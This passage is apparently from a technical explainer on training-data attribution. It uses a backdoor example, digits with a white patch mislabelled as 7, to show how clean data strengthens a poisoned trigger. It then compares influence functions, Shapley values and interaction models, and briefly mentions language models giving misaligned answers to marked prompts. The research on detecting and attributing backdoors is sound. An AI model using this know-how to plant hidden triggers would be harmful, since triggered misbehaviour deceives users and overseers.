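The simplest case involves a small network already trained to recognise handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and wrongly labelled 7. The training set also had 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7.

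They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch. The network now classified 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, but at most 0.3% of digits without the patch. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the network saw each mislabelled image about 8 times instead of 38, yet it learned more about the patch from them. The effect depended on which digits they added. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

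The results on the digits 0 to 4 suggest why. Without the clean images, the network labelled nearly all the patched ones 7, but also 83.5% of the unpatched ones. It had mostly linked the label 7 to the shapes of those digits rather than to the patch. The clean images contradict that link, which leaves the patch as the feature that predicts the wrong label.

In a language model, the share of misaligned answers to marked prompts was 7% without the clean data and 16% with it.

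### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression as a possible explanation. One feature stands for the task, such as the shape of a digit from 0 to 4, and the other for the marker. Let t be how much the task contributes to the model's output and m how much the marker contributes. The output should be 1 on the marked examples, which have both features, and 0 on the clean examples, which have only the task. With n₁ marked and n₀ clean examples, training minimises

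n₁(1 − t − m)² + n₀t² + at² + cm².

The first two terms are the errors on the two sets of examples. The last two are a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. The constant a is much smaller than c because a network represents the task more strongly than it represents a small patch, so it can use the task with a smaller parameter change.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

m = 1 / [1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + n₀)] and t = cm / (a + n₀).

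The marker contribution m is also the gap between the classes, since it is the difference in output between two inputs that differ only in the marker. With a = 1 and c = 10, the results are:

| Training data | Task contribution (t) | Marker contribution (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 marked examples | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 40 clean examples | 0 | 0 |
| 40 marked and 40 clean examples | 0.16 | 0.67 |

With only marked examples, any t and m that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, and the penalty makes t ten times as large as m. Once the 40 clean examples are added, a large t produces errors on all of them, so the marker has to account for the output instead. The sentences with the opposite prefix in Han and Tsvetkov's experiment separated prefix from length in a similar way.

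Clean examples from an unrelated task don't contain the task feature, so they leave m at 0.09. This matches the control in which extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s didn't help. Clean data also can't make up for a shortage of marked examples. With 10 marked examples instead of 40, m stays below 0.5 no matter how many clean examples there are.

A similar pattern appears in conditioning experiments. If a light and a tone always come before food, an animal that strongly associates the light with food learns little about the tone. Showing the light without food weakens that association, and the animal can then learn to associate the tone with food. Clarke and colleagues point to the Rescorla–Wagner model, which predicts this pattern.

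The regression is only a hypothesis about what happens in a network. It can't explain why a network sometimes learns the difference from a very large number of marked examples without any clean data. It also leaves out batches, the small groups of examples a network trains on at each step. When there were only 50 marked digits, adding more clean ones eventually lowered the rate, probably because most batches no longer contained a marked digit.

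### Which examples are responsible?

Deleting the 40 marked examples lowers the gap from 0.67 to 0, and deleting the 40 clean ones instead lowers it to 0.09. By the counterfactual definition, the marked examples contribute 0.67 and the clean ones 0.58. These contributions add up to 1.25, almost twice the actual gap, because most of the gap appears only when both sets are present. Deleting either set removes that shared part, so it counts fully toward both contributions.

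Of the two deletions, only removing the marked examples stops the model from producing the unwanted output. Removing the clean examples raises t from 0.16 to 0.89, so the model produces that output on nearly every input from the task, marked or not. This is why the digit classifier labelled 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7.

Someone looking for the cause of the gap by reading the training data would find the mislabelled digits but never the clean ones, because nothing is wrong with a correctly labelled 3. An accurate attribution method should still give that 3 a positive score for the gap.

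The score of a marked example also depends on what else is in the dataset. If the model trains on the 40 marked examples alone, deleting one of them changes the gap by 0.00005. With the clean examples present, deleting the same one changes it by 0.003, more than fifty times as much. Clarke and colleagues warn that auditing part of a dataset on its own can miss effects that appear only when that part is mixed with similar harmless data.

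The same problem affects the test of adding suspected examples to data that doesn't produce a behaviour. If the behaviour still doesn't appear, the examples may be irrelevant, or the base data may lack the contrast that would make them have an effect. Coding problems, for example, might be too unlike emotional conversations to provide that contrast.

The pairs in OLMo 2's preference data that reward refusal may have provided such a contrast. If most of them lack formatting instructions, they could have strengthened the link between formatting and compliance, even though each one teaches the model to refuse.

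### What a single score leaves out

No additive datamodel fits the table above. If the marked set scores 0.09 and the clean set 0, which are the effects of adding each alone, the predicted gap with both sets is 0.09 instead of 0.67. If the marked set scores 0.67 and the clean set 0.58, which are the effects of deleting each when both are present, the predicted gap with neither set is −0.58 instead of 0.

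Summed influence functions underestimate the effect of deleting a whole set, as they can for groups of similar loan records. Each example, marked or clean, has an influence of about 0.003 on the gap. The sum over either set is about 0.11, which is five to six times too small. Gopher's second-order estimate would raise this to only about 0.2.

The influence scores are accurate for deleting one example and would be reasonably accurate for small random deletions. A random half of the data would contain about 20 examples of each kind and give a gap of about 0.5. As with D3M, the linear datamodeling score would not reveal the problem, because random subsets almost never leave out all the clean examples.

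*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate the error of the best possible additive datamodel without fitting one. If that error is large, adjusting the scores won't help, and the researcher needs a different kind of model.

### Averaging over subsets

One alternative is to measure an example's effect in many different training sets and take the average. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, did this with the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a reward among players who earned it together. For n examples or groups of examples, the value of group i is

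φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, V(S) is the outcome of training on S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. This is the same as adding the groups in a random order and averaging how much the outcome changes when i joins.

Two sets can be added in only two orders. If the marked set comes first, it adds 0.09 and the clean set then adds 0.58. If the clean set comes first, the clean set adds nothing and the marked set then adds 0.67. Each set's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 0.38 for the marked set and 0.29 for the clean set. These values add up to 0.67, the total effect of both sets, so the shared part is no longer counted twice.

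But the Shapley value is still one number per set. Suppose instead that the marked set always contributed 0.38 and the clean set always contributed 0.29, whether or not the other was present. The Shapley values would not change, but deleting the clean set would leave a gap of 0.38 instead of 0.09. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, without further assumptions, no procedure that uses only Shapley values can be guaranteed to predict better than chance which of two training subsets gives the better outcome.

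They also show that Shapley values do work if a dataset is a mixture of good and bad examples and swapping a bad one for a good one never makes the model worse. The good examples then get the highest values. This assumption can fail for the patched digits. In the regression, adding one clean example to the 40 marked ones raises the gap from 0.09 to 0.16, while adding another marked example hardly changes it.

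Keeping the effects separate is more informative than averaging them. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* describes a curve for each group, showing its average effect when every other group is present with probability p. The curve is 0.09 + 0.58p for the marked set and 0.58p for the clean set. Leave-one-out takes the value at p = 1, and the Shapley value is the average over all p. A rising curve means a group matters more when others are present, and a falling curve means others can replace it. If a group's effect never depends on the others, its curve is flat.

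Exact Shapley values require training on every subset, or over a million runs for 20 groups. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the amount of training by adding data in randomly sampled orders and stopping once the model performs almost as well as it does on all the data. They mostly used simple models and small datasets. In one experiment, they calculated values for 22 health centres instead of thousands of individual patients. Grouping data this way makes the approach practical.

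*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by computing Shapley values for each training step and adding them up. With enough memory, the simplest version takes about as long as ordinary training. However, it scores each example by adding up gradient products, as TracIn does, so it ignores interactions between examples within a step. A second-order version includes these interactions, but both versions start each step from the parameters that training on the full dataset has produced so far. If clean images change what the network learns from marked ones hundreds of steps later, neither version separates out that effect, because it is already part of those parameters.

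### Adding terms for pairs

The regression example needs only one extra term. Let M be 1 if the marked set is present and 0 otherwise, and let C be the same for the clean set. Then

gap = 0.09M + 0.58MC.

This matches all the results in the table and shows directly that the clean set has no effect without the marked one. The difficulty is the number of terms, since 24 groups form 276 pairs, but 10,000 individual examples form about 50 million.

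*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* compares the options on a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, some interchangeable and others useful only in combination. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on each of up to 1,024 subsets, out of nearly 17 million possible ones, then predicted the results for new subsets. An error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average:

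| Type of prediction | Error with 512 subsets | Error with 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| With pairs | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Tensor network (CP version) | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Doubling the number of training runs barely improved the additive predictions, which suggests that most of their error came from leaving out interactions. The tensor network did best because it can represent interactions among many groups without a separate term for each combination. The task was designed to have strong interactions, though. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, the additive model explained 58% of the variation between subsets, the model with pairs 57% and the tensor network 67%.

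Pairs may not be enough for the patched digits either, because the effect of combining marked and clean images depended on a third group of images. The clean images raised the error rate on patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s only because the training set also contained correctly labelled examples of those digits. Without those examples, nothing taught a network trained on the marked images to give any label other than 7.

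Other methods estimate interactions with less retraining or none. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) replaces the additive prediction with a nonlinear one that takes similar compute, and reports a correlation with leave-one-out estimates 25% higher than that of existing methods. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for each pair of examples to the usual sum of influences. For logistic regression, it proves that two similar examples are complementary if their labels differ and redundant if their labels match. A patched 3 labelled 7 and an ordinary 3 labelled 3 are similar examples with different labels.

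However, the added term comes from curvature in the measured behaviour, meaning how its gradient changes as the parameters move. In the regression example, the gap is the marker's contribution, which is proportional to one parameter and so has no curvature. The correction would therefore be zero, and the estimates for deleting a whole set would stay at 0.11. The interaction in this case comes entirely from how the parameters respond to the data. The correction could still help with a curved measure such as the loss, and it tracked retraining much better than plain sums did in six combinations of dataset and model.

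A researcher who already suspects a marker can measure how the marked and clean examples interact without estimating every other interaction. This takes four kinds of training run: with both sets, with only the marked examples, with only the clean ones, and with neither. Each kind should be repeated with several random seeds, and the rest of the data has to stay the same because it may also affect the result. Each further set doubles the number of combinations, so this works only after another method has narrowed the search to a few candidates.
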